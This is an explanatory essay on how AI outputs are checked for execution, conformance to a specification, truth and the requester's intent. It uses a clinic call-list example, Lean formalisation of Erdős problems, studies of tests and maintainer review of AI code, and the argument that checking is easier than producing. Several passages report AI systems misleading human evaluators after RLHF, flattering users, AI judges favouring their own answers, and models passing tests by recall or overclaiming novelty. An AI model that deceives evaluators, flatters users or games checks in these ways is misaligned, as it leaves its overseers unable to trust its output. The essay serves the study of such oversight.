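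Of the 80 errors, 48 were recurring mistakes in writing the logic in Lean, and 21 were misreadings of the English description. A typical logic mistake is to write "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element" where the author meant "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element". No result can satisfy the first version when the list is empty. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of them.

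Sosso and colleagues also tried having the agent guess every reasonable reading of a problem. For 105 problems where its earlier guided attempt had not matched the reference, it wrote 290 specifications. Only 15 of these matched, covering 11 problems. The readings differed most often over which inputs the program had to handle, such as empty lists. A requester could settle most such questions in a sentence if asked.

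In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) describes a system for finding such questions. Two AI models separately turn a request into formal rules, without seeing each other's work or the finished program. If their rules differ, the system looks for a case that one set allows and the other forbids, and asks the requester about it. A single case can show that at least one set is wrong, but no procedure can prove that a formal rule matches what the requester meant.

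The system also looks for rules that conflict. In one example, a shop asks for a checkout program that gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more and never lowers the total when items are added. Shipping otherwise costs $4.99, so a $49.99 order comes to $54.98 while a $50 order comes to $50, and no program can obey both rules. Three language models each noticed the conflict and resolved it differently. Each then wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its own program passed all of them. The shop's owner might have preferred any of the three solutions or none of them.

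Every program broke a rule, which is unsurprising because Shashank planted a conflict in each of the ten programming requests, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary requests. It is more useful to know that the models' own tests missed all 33 violations, while Shashank's system missed three. Those three came from one task in which all three models gave an ambiguous phrase the same meaning it had in both sets of formal rules, so the system had no disagreement to put to the requester.

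### Agreeing on the statement in advance

One reply to the Erdős cases is to have experts settle the statement before any AI system attempts it. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for the benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom picked the version that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest one. Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which AI had written. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves the identical statement, with every definition unchanged.

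This makes a pass much stronger evidence about meaning, because a system cannot choose an easier reading and nobody can adjust the statement afterwards to suit the proof. In Epoch's first run, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Those scores soon became dated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the problems.

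Statements agreed in advance have also helped to confirm results from elsewhere. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, was announced, a formal proof confirmed that it disproved the Lean statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. Mathematicians therefore did not have to wonder whether someone had written the statement to fit the counterexample.

Vetting doesn't remove every error, though. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each contribution to the same collection, yet its contributors have still fixed 291 unfaithful statements. They sort the causes into three levels: (1) the English is accurate and explicit but the translation is wrong, (2) the English leaves something unsaid, and (3) the English is itself mistaken. At least 83% of the fixes were at the first level. In Feng and colleagues' study, by contrast, most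 misses came from conventions missing from the request.

A later audit of 100 of the collection's statements, most of them solved problems and test cases, found that at least 14 were still unfaithful. Seven of these were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three weakened the intended claim, which lets a system pass by proving too little. So vetting had left fairly few opportunities for false acceptance.

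Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the 18 AI-written statements may contain errors and reports that Epoch is seeking further expert review. Epoch's main FrontierMath set, which uses questions with final answers instead of Lean statements, needed more correction. A June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

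AI systems can also help with the vetting. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the Formal Conjectures collection, and its successes mostly expose faulty statements, so a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the question. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the English version needed several extra conditions, and its maintainers rewrote it.

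The reply works best for statements that many people will use for a long time, because one expert review then serves many attempts. A mathematician can reasonably spend a day reviewing the statement of a conjecture that every new model will be tested on. But the clinic's manager will use the request only once, and spending a day perfecting it would take more time than phoning a few patients unnecessarily.

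Knowing what a requester meant also doesn't settle what they wanted the output for. Mathematicians usually want a proof for its ideas as well as to learn whether a statement is true. Adamczewski and Bloom write that experts have not yet digested GPT-6 Astra's proofs, and that the proofs' effect on mathematics will depend on people understanding them. Problem 124 is a simpler example of the difference. The solution answers Erdős's question if he meant exactly what he wrote in 1997, but Bloom compared it to solutions found in mathematical competitions.

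### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Software projects offer better data on whether an output serves the requester's purpose, because somebody has to decide whether to use each proposed change. In open-source projects, maintainers review these changes and merge the acceptable ones into the main version. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how often maintainers would merge changes written by AI.

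The changes came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its solution. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

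METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR used this figure as the baseline for a good change and divided every model's merge rate by it, so a model with a merge rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR reports that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. The adjustment assumes that reviewers turn down good AI-written changes as often as they did the human ones, which nobody can confirm from these data.

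Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change did not fix the reported problem, or contained bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the last of these reasons, poor code quality, clearly separates the requester's purpose from the literal request. A change that does not fix the problem has failed to do what the request asked, and the tests missed it. A change with poor code may do everything the request asked and still make the project harder to maintain for the people who will work on it for years. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes then failed on quality alone, so its merge rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where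 GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR cautions that its study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The gap seemed to widen with newer models, but METR considers that evidence weak, and the trend disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best of their time.

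The study therefore supports only the claim that, for these models and projects, passing the tests was not enough to conclude that maintainers would want the change. Models have improved a great deal since, and the current size of the gap is unknown.

### Tests that reject valid code

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing changes across 27 tasks, and they found a valid change in only one task. But the tests are less reliable on tasks that models find hard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely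 difficult or impossible.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details that the problem did not require. In one task, the programmer has to make a diagram tool use the type information in Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task's description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

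These are false rejections, the opposite of the error METR measured. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and METR's sample of failing changes was small. OpenAI also judged the tasks, not individual solutions, and a solution that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. If all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

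A model can also pass overly strict tests by remembering details of the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Its solution passed because it knew what the original programmer had done, which is different from working out what the request needed.

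OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions through. Human reviewers chose the second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while AI agents and a researcher chose it in 4.1% in another review.

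False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in a total score. If tests wrongly pass 10 of 100 solutions and wrongly fail 10 others, the pass rate is correct, but a person who relies on the verdicts will be wrong about 20 solutions. METR's result therefore means that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which changes a project would want, not that every score is too high.

### When the requester approves

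METR's maintainers were experts with time to read the code, yet they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the disagreements were about the last few improvements. Standards may also have changed since the original decisions. Either way, approval depends partly on who reviews a change and when.

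A more serious problem arises when developers train a model to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with rewards based on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to judge each output, which was either an answer to a question about a long passage or a program. After the training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were not generally more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

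Those models are now old, and the reviewers had little time, so the figures should not be applied to current systems. But a similar problem soon appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users had liked its individual replies, even though it served them worse overall. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery.

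Requesters increasingly leave approval to another AI model, which has biases of its own. Amster and colleagues review studies in which AI judges favoured answers because of their position on the page or because the judges had written them. In a 2026 study they cite, showing a judge an earlier score shifted its grade even though the score carried no information about quality.

For some requests, the requester's approval is nearly enough to show that the output serves what they wanted. Someone who asks for a poem to enjoy has mostly got what they wanted if they enjoy it. But the clinic's manager wanted patients examined, and cannot tell from a list whether that will happen. The manager's approval would be better evidence after the receptionist had made the first ten calls, and better still after some of those patients had come in.

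## When passing one check implies passing another

People rarely run all four checks on an output, so they may infer the result of one from another. The clinic's manager, for example, might have a proof that the program follows the 365-day rule and infer that 41 patients are overdue. Without further assumptions, that inference is valid only if conformance entails truth, meaning that no output could meet its specification and still be false. A single counterexample disproves an entailment like this, and there is one for each of the twelve possible inferences from passing one check to passing another.

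The table assumes perfect checkers, which make no false acceptances or false rejections.

| Passes | Fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Conformance | The computer runs the program without error, but the program compares the dates the wrong way round. |
| Execution | Truth | A correct run gives 41, but the file lacks some recent check-ups. |
| Execution | Intent | A correct run prints record numbers, but the receptionist needs phone numbers. |
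| Conformance | Execution | The program follows the rule, but the service took the number 41 from a run on last month's file. |
| Conformance | Truth | The program follows the rule, but some patients on its list had a check-up at another clinic. |
| Conformance | Intent | The program follows the rule, so it lists patients who have died. |
| Truth | Execution | The service guesses 41 without running anything, and 41 patients happen to be overdue. |
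| Truth | Conformance | The program wrongly lists one record and wrongly omits another, so the total is still right. |
| Truth | Intent | The service sends only the correct total, but the receptionist needs names. |
| Intent | Execution | The list is what the manager wanted, but the service made it with a different program from the one it named. |
| Intent | Conformance | The program skips patients who already have an appointment, as the manager wanted, but this breaks the rule. |
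| Intent | Truth | The list has the right people to call, but the sentence above it gives the wrong total. |

Some of these counterexamples depend on what the requester wants. If the manager needed an accurate total for an annual report, the wrong total in the last row would also fail the intent check. If an auditor wants to know which model a provider runs, an output must pass the execution check to pass the intent check. In such cases, passing the intent check implies passing another check, but only for that requester.

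An output can pass three of the checks and still fail the fourth. Suppose the manager wants to phone everyone without a recent visit on file to update the records. The program follows the rule, it ran correctly, and the list is what the manager needs. The sentence "41 patients are overdue" is still false if some of them had a check-up elsewhere.

The same gaps occur in practice, as with the correct Erdős proofs that answered unintended questions and the tested code that maintainers would have rejected. Another case came in October 2025, when OpenAI celebrated GPT-5's solutions to ten Erdős problems as new mathematics. According to Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026), the model had found the solutions in the existing literature. They were still useful to the website that listed the problems as open.

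Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, warn that a training run can keep executing without producing the dependable improvements developers want. They also distinguish between reliable execution and an adequate specification for the programs that score the outputs.

### The clinic's list, patient by patient

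Suppose the program ran correctly on today's file and listed exactly the 41 records that fit the 365-day rule. The receptionist then finds out the facts about every patient, including those not on the list.

| Group | Patients | On the list? | Overdue? | Should the clinic call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue, with no complications | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overdue, but moved away | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
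| Overdue, but already have an appointment | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Had a check-up at another clinic | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Overdue, but someone mistyped the date of the last visit | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total for "yes"** | | **41** | **38** | **32** |

The output passes the execution and conformance checks. The program follows the rule when it omits the three patients in the last group, because the rule applies to the dates in the file, and the mistyped dates make their visits look recent.

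The sentence "41 patients are overdue" fails the truth check because the correct number is 38. The count is off by only three, but the program put nine patients in the wrong group. If someone had mistyped six dates instead of three, the correct number would have been 41 and the sentence would have been true, even though twelve patients would have been in the wrong group.

For the manager's purpose, 29 of the 41 calls on the list are useful, a precision of about 71%. The list includes 29 of the 32 calls the clinic should make, a recall of about 91%. At five minutes each, the 12 unnecessary calls take an hour, though some of them will at least correct a record.

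The three missing patients are probably the more serious problem. The receptionist will discover the unnecessary calls by making them, but won't find out who is missing by phoning everyone on the list. Whether the list passes the intent check depends on how many errors of each kind the manager can accept. A manager who would otherwise have phoned nobody may be happy with the list, but one who promised to reach every overdue patient should not be.

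### Bridge premises

The manager's inference from the 365-day rule to the call list can be made valid by adding assumptions. Each one is a bridge premise, an extra assumption that people need in order to get from one kind of pass to another. The clinic needs three:

| Bridge premise | What it says at the clinic | Patients for whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | Each date in the file is the date of that patient's last visit to the clinic. | 3 with mistyped dates |
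| Matching terms | A patient is overdue exactly when the last visit to the clinic was more than 365 days ago. | 6 who had a check-up elsewhere |
| Complete purpose | The clinic should call every overdue patient and nobody else. | 4 who moved away and 2 with appointments |

The conformance check establishes that the program lists exactly the records whose dates are more than 365 days old, and the execution check establishes that a run on today's file gave 41 of them. If the data are accurate, 41 patients last visited more than 365 days ago. If the terms match as well, 41 patients are overdue, so the sentence is true. If the statement of purpose is also complete, those 41 patients are the ones to call. (The argument also assumes that no patient has two records, which shows how easily such a premise escapes notice.)

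To infer conformance from a correct run, the manager also needs to know that the program itself follows the rule. To infer execution from conformance, the manager needs to know that the number came from running this program on today's file.

Software engineers have terms for some of these assumptions. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes a requirement, which expresses what the customer wants, from a domain assumption, which describes how the world is with or without the software. A "designation" is an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the world. The clinic's rule needs a designation for "last visit", because somebody has to decide whether a visit for a flu jab counts. A proof about the program relies on that decision without checking it.

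Testing the premises therefore requires knowledge of the clinic. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, describes validating requirements as highly dependent on such knowledge. The receptionist may know that many patients use another clinic near their work, which a programmer would have no reason to suspect.

A requester can sometimes replace a bridge premise by adding a clause to the specification. The clinic could require the program to skip patients with future appointments, since its booking system already records these. This would remove two unnecessary calls and raise the useful share of the list from 29/41 (about 71%) to 29/39 (about 74%). The manager would still have to assume that the booking system is accurate, but that is probably safer than assuming that no overdue patient has booked.

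### How small risks add up

A bridge premise can be useful without being certain. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests like the clinic's, and each of three premises (the data are accurate, the terms match and the purpose is complete) fails for at most 5% of them, or 50 requests. Then at most 150 requests have any failure, so all three premises hold for at least 850, or 85%.

This bound applies whether or not the failures are independent. If some requests have two or three failures, fewer than 150 requests are affected. If each premise fails exactly 5% of the time, all three hold 0.95³, or about 85.7%, of the time when failures are independent, and 95% of the time when failures always occur together. The lowest possible value, 85%, occurs when no request has more than one failure.

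If each of n premises fails with probability at most p, they all hold with probability at least 1 − np. For ten premises at 5%, this lower bound is 50%. For twenty it is zero, so the failure rates alone don't guarantee any chance that all the premises hold.

The 5% has to be the failure rate among outputs that passed the original check, which may be higher than the rate among requests in general. Suppose 50 of 1,000 mathematical problems are misstated in a way that makes them easy, as some of the Erdős problems were. An AI system solves all 50 and 10% of the other 950, giving 145 correct solutions. About 34% of those solutions answer a misstated problem, even though only 5% of the problems were misstated.

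People also have to decide what counts as one failure. If the clinic's file has 2,000 dates and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, there is only about a 14% chance that every date is right. A premise about the whole file will therefore probably fail, even though the file is quite accurate.

Counting failures patient by patient avoids this problem but can overstate how well the program works. If the clinic in the worked example has 1,000 patients, the premises fail for only 15 of them, so the program makes the right choice for 98.5% of patients. Yet 12 of the 41 calls on its list are unnecessary. The percentage is high because most patients are not overdue, and leaving them off the list counts as a correct choice.

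### Sudoku

For some requests, the bridge premises are so secure that people can ignore them. A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits filled in. A solution keeps those digits and has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. A checker can confirm this by comparing the grid with the original puzzle and looking at the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

If the completed grid passes the check, the claim "this is a solution" is true, because a solution is a grid that follows the puzzle's rules. The grid also serves the purpose of anyone who just wants the puzzle solved. The rules involve only digits and cells, which the checker has access to, so nobody has to check whether the terms match something outside the grid.

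Even here, execution needs a separate check. A program may report that it worked out the answer when it copied it from the back of the newspaper, and the grid would look the same. A grid that conforms may also fail to meet the requester's intent. Someone learning to play may want a hint, while a puzzle designer may want to know that the puzzle has only one solution, which a single completed grid does not show. If somebody mistypes one of the original digits, a program can correctly solve the wrong puzzle.

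### A counterexample that anyone can check

Pure mathematics is like Sudoku in that a proof can settle whether a claim is true. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, was about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule changes volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output.

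In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the formula, which turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some algebra, but the other condition takes only arithmetic. The inputs (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16) all give (0, 2, 0), so the output does not determine the input. A reader who checks both conditions has shown that the conjecture is false, without relying on a file that might be out of date.

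### The invariant subspace problem

The statement is harder to get right in the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's Claude settled in December 2026. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules that turn vectors into vectors and preserve addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator sends every vector in the subspace to a vector in the same subspace. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) sends each point on the x-axis to a point on the x-axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace.

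On a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional space such as ℓ² also has such a subspace that is closed. The vectors in ℓ² are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A bounded operator stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

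Experts had announced the opposite answer before. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that such a subspace always exists, but they withdrew it after someone found a gap within days (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). In 2023, Per Enflo, who was well known for solving open problems, posted a 13-page paper with the same conclusion (The Conversation, *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*).

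Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator on ℓ² whose only closed invariant subspaces are the zero vector and the whole space. The operator is a limit of operators built from larger and larger finite-dimensional blocks, with small perturbations connecting copies of the same block. The proof assumes that another closed invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Anthropic also published a Lean version of the proof.

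Concluding that the famous problem is settled still requires the premise that the Lean statement faithfully expresses it. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this in its own files. No automatic check confirms that the Lean statement expresses the famous problem instead of a weaker one, so people have to read the statement.

The files also list differences between the Lean version and the paper. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit to obtain the operator, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. These differences matter for whether Lean checked the paper's exact argument, but they do not affect the answer to the problem as long as the final Lean statement is the right one.

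Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) examined that statement separately from the proof. The auditors ran the proof through three checkers, and all three accepted it. They then replaced each term in the statement with its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns bounded operators and closed subspaces of a Hilbert space, such as ℓ². The same statement about Banach spaces, which are more general, would have been true but not new, because Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples there decades ago.

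When the auditors also removed the word "closed", Lean no longer accepted the proof, and they proved that the altered statement is false. For any operator T and nonzero vector v, all finite combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on form an invariant subspace, because applying T to a combination gives another one. This subspace can never fill ℓ², so every operator has an invariant subspace of this kind, though it may not be closed.

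If the statement is faithful and the proof is valid, the result is true and any claim that contradicts it is false. That includes Enflo's 2023 conclusion, even though Claude's paper does not identify the mistake in his argument.

As with the Jacobian counterexample, an existing Lean statement helped when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that their theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The *Formal Conjectures* collection includes small test statements for its definitions. For example, a definition of "prime number" should make it possible to prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not.

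The checker must also be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof pass. Such bugs are a good reason to run several independently written checkers, as the auditors did.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not yet given mathematicians the ideas they usually also want from a proof. Internazionale reports that it first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean code, and that Kevin Buzzard told Al Jazeera mathematicians did not yet know why the theorem was true.

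### Why requests about the world are different

Two clinics could have identical files, yet at one all 41 patients on the list are overdue, while at the other six of them had a check-up elsewhere. The same program gives both clinics the same output, and any check that uses only the request, the program and the file must give both the same verdict. For one of the clinics, that verdict on "41 patients are overdue" will be wrong. More computing power cannot help, because the checker has no information that distinguishes the clinics, although phoning the patients could provide it.

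In Sudoku, by contrast, two people with the same puzzle and the same completed grid are either both right or both wrong. Success on puzzles is therefore weak evidence about requests that depend on the world, including when people use puzzles in arguments about training AI systems. Zave puts the contrast strongly when she writes that for software requirements the environment is "the only thing".

The clinic's situation also changes after the program has run, because patients book appointments and move house. A call list that was correct on Monday may include an unnecessary call by Wednesday, whereas a solved Sudoku or a valid proof stays correct.

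Everyone who asks for a Sudoku solution means almost the same thing, and the rules fit into two sentences. But the manager's purpose has conditions that may become clear only when the receptionist phones someone who has moved away. Adding a clause about addresses fixes that problem, though the next call may reveal another condition.

Some practical requests don't have these difficulties. If the manager wants a list of names in alphabetical order, or a spreadsheet in a different file format, the checker may already have everything that matters. A request is harder to check when its success depends on something outside the material the checker has. The service could have avoided the false sentence by writing "41 records show no visit in the last 365 days". A proof about the program and a correct run on today's file would fully establish that claim, but somebody at the clinic would still have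 to find out which patients to call.

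## The argument that checking is easier than producing

If checking work takes less effort than doing it, people may be able to oversee AI systems on tasks that they would do slowly or badly themselves. This matters a lot for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some AI developers plan to have AI systems do most of this research. The results will influence how they build later systems, so somebody has to notice when the results are wrong.

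In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but need only an AI system that can make more progress on it than they can, so that they can spend their time evaluating its work. That year Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, argued that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who doubted that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment.

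The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In most fields, evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is like most fields in this respect.
3. If evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, people can tell good AI-produced alignment research from bad.
4. If people can tell good from bad, they can train AI systems on their verdicts and discard whatever fails.
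5. Therefore, people can get alignment research that they can rely on from AI systems.

Leike defends the argument, but he writes that his evidence for the first premise strongly suggests the second without implying it. He also expects people to have help from AI assistants. In recursive reward modelling, the method he favours, people train these assistants by judging their work, then use them to help judge difficult work. In an online exchange earlier that year, he thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad alignment proposal. He was more hopeful that people with AI assistants would be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

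The argument can go wrong in two places. First, "evaluating" has to mean the same kind of check in the third premise as in the evidence for the first. Second, the step from "easier than producing" to "people can do it" in the third premise requires checking to be easy enough for people, not just easier than producing.

### Problems that come with a fast checker

Leike's first examples are formal problems, and he appeals to a famous conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP. Both letters stand for classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if there is a program V, the checker, that takes an input x and a proposed piece of evidence w, called a witness, and meets three conditions:

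- If the answer for x is yes, V(x, w) accepts at least one reasonably short w.
- If the answer for x is no, V(x, w) rejects every w.
- V is fast, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

Suppose the clinic wants to divide its 41 patients among three sessions, but has to keep certain pairs of patients apart. The input x is the list of patients and forbidden pairs, and the question is whether a suitable division exists. A witness w is a proposed division. The checker V looks up each forbidden pair and rejects w if both patients are in the same session. V looks up at most 820 pairs, while there are 3⁴¹ possible divisions, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁹. A good program would still solve a case this small quickly, but no known program stays fast on every such list as the number of patients grows.

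The class P contains the problems that a program can solve fast without a witness. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then some problems with a fast checker, including the clinic's, cannot be solved fast. For these problems, the first premise is true in a precise sense.

However, a problem is in NP only if it has a fast checker, and V performs a conformance check. Using P ≠ NP as evidence that checking is generally easy is like surveying people at a swimming pool to find out how many people can swim. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this objection in 2022, arguing that the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding among problems that are easy to check.

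The definition also treats "yes" and "no" differently. If the AI service finds a division, it can hand that division over for checking. If it reports that no division exists, it may have nothing short to hand over, because the report is true only if all 3⁴¹ divisions fail. Similarly, "This code has no security flaw" is true only if every possible attack fails.

### Leike's examples, sorted by kind of check

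Leike's other examples come from everyday life. They all involve judging something, but the judges compare it with different standards.

| Example | What the judge decides | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems | Whether a solution satisfies the stated conditions | Conformance |
| Sports and games | Who won under the rules | Conformance, which also settles the truth |
| Smartphones | Whether the phone suits the buyer | Intent |
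| Jobs | Whether an employee helps the company achieve its aims | Intent |
| Food supplements | Whether the product contains what the label lists and has the benefits it promises | Truth |
| Conference papers | Whether to accept the paper | None of the four |

Sports resemble Sudoku because the rules determine the result. The team with more goals has won, and no fact outside the match could show otherwise. Leike adds that spectators can also tell who is ahead, though he admits this can be difficult in chess. He explains that people enjoy watching a sport only if it is easy to judge and hard to play well. His explanation is good, but it implies that sports are a poor sample of human work, since people chose them partly because they are easy to judge.

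The smartphone is better evidence, because buyers have vague needs and can still compare phones far more easily than they could build one. They can hold the phone, use it for a week and read what other owners think after a year. For jobs, Leike's argument is economic. Companies can't spend as much effort evaluating an employee as the employee spends working, so if cheaper evaluation told them nothing, their promotions and firings would be essentially random. The argument requires only that companies judge better than chance, and Leike doesn't claim that they judge perfectly.

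Leike himself grants that food supplements are hard to check. Finding out what a pill contains takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take it and see how they feel. He observes that poor products often flood such markets.

This matters because much alignment research makes claims about the world. "This training method makes the model honest" is more like "this supplement protects your heart" than like a football score. A user may see no difference between a model that is honest and one that only seems so. Unlike supplement buyers, researchers have laboratories, and the argument depends on how much they can detect there.

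None of Leike's examples is an execution check. Freivalds' test for matrix products would have been a good example for his argument, because its guarantee doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

### Reviewers who agree with each other

The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The organisers had two committees review the same papers independently, and the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. He finds this agreement remarkable for so little effort, and notes that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight.

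How impressive 77% agreement is depends on how many papers the committees accept. Suppose each accepts 25 out of 100. If both chose at random, they would agree on 62.5 papers on average, mostly because both would reject most papers. With 77 agreements, both committees accept 13.5 papers on average, and each accepts 11.5 that the other rejects. A second committee would therefore accept only about 54% of the first committee's choices. That is well above the 25% expected from chance, but nearly half of the accepted papers were still accepted partly by luck.

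More importantly, agreement shows that judges are consistent, which doesn't verify a paper in any of the four senses. Two committees may agree because a paper is right, or because both like its topic and neither reran its experiments. Disagreement is more informative, because if each paper deserves one verdict, one committee is wrong about each of the 23 disputed papers. The two committees therefore average at least 11.5 errors each per 100 papers. The 77 agreements set no upper limit on their errors, because both committees could be wrong about the same paper.

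Leike says the example supports his claim at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, since the committee's decision settles whether the author succeeded. He also asks whether people would count it against his plan if reviewers agreed no more often than chance. They should, because reviewers who agree no more often than chance can't both be tracking the quality of the work. Agreement above chance is therefore some evidence that reviewers can recognise good research, but it can't show how often they do.

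### Halting programs and household goods

Wentworth's counterexample to the general claim that checking is easier uses programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "41" will do. But Turing proved that no general method can check whether any given program halts. Halting is a precise property, so this is a conformance check, the kind for which the argument looks strongest.

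The producer can choose a program that is easy to understand, while the checker has to check whatever program it receives. Programmers face a mild form of this problem when they find it easier to write a function themselves than to work out what someone else's does.

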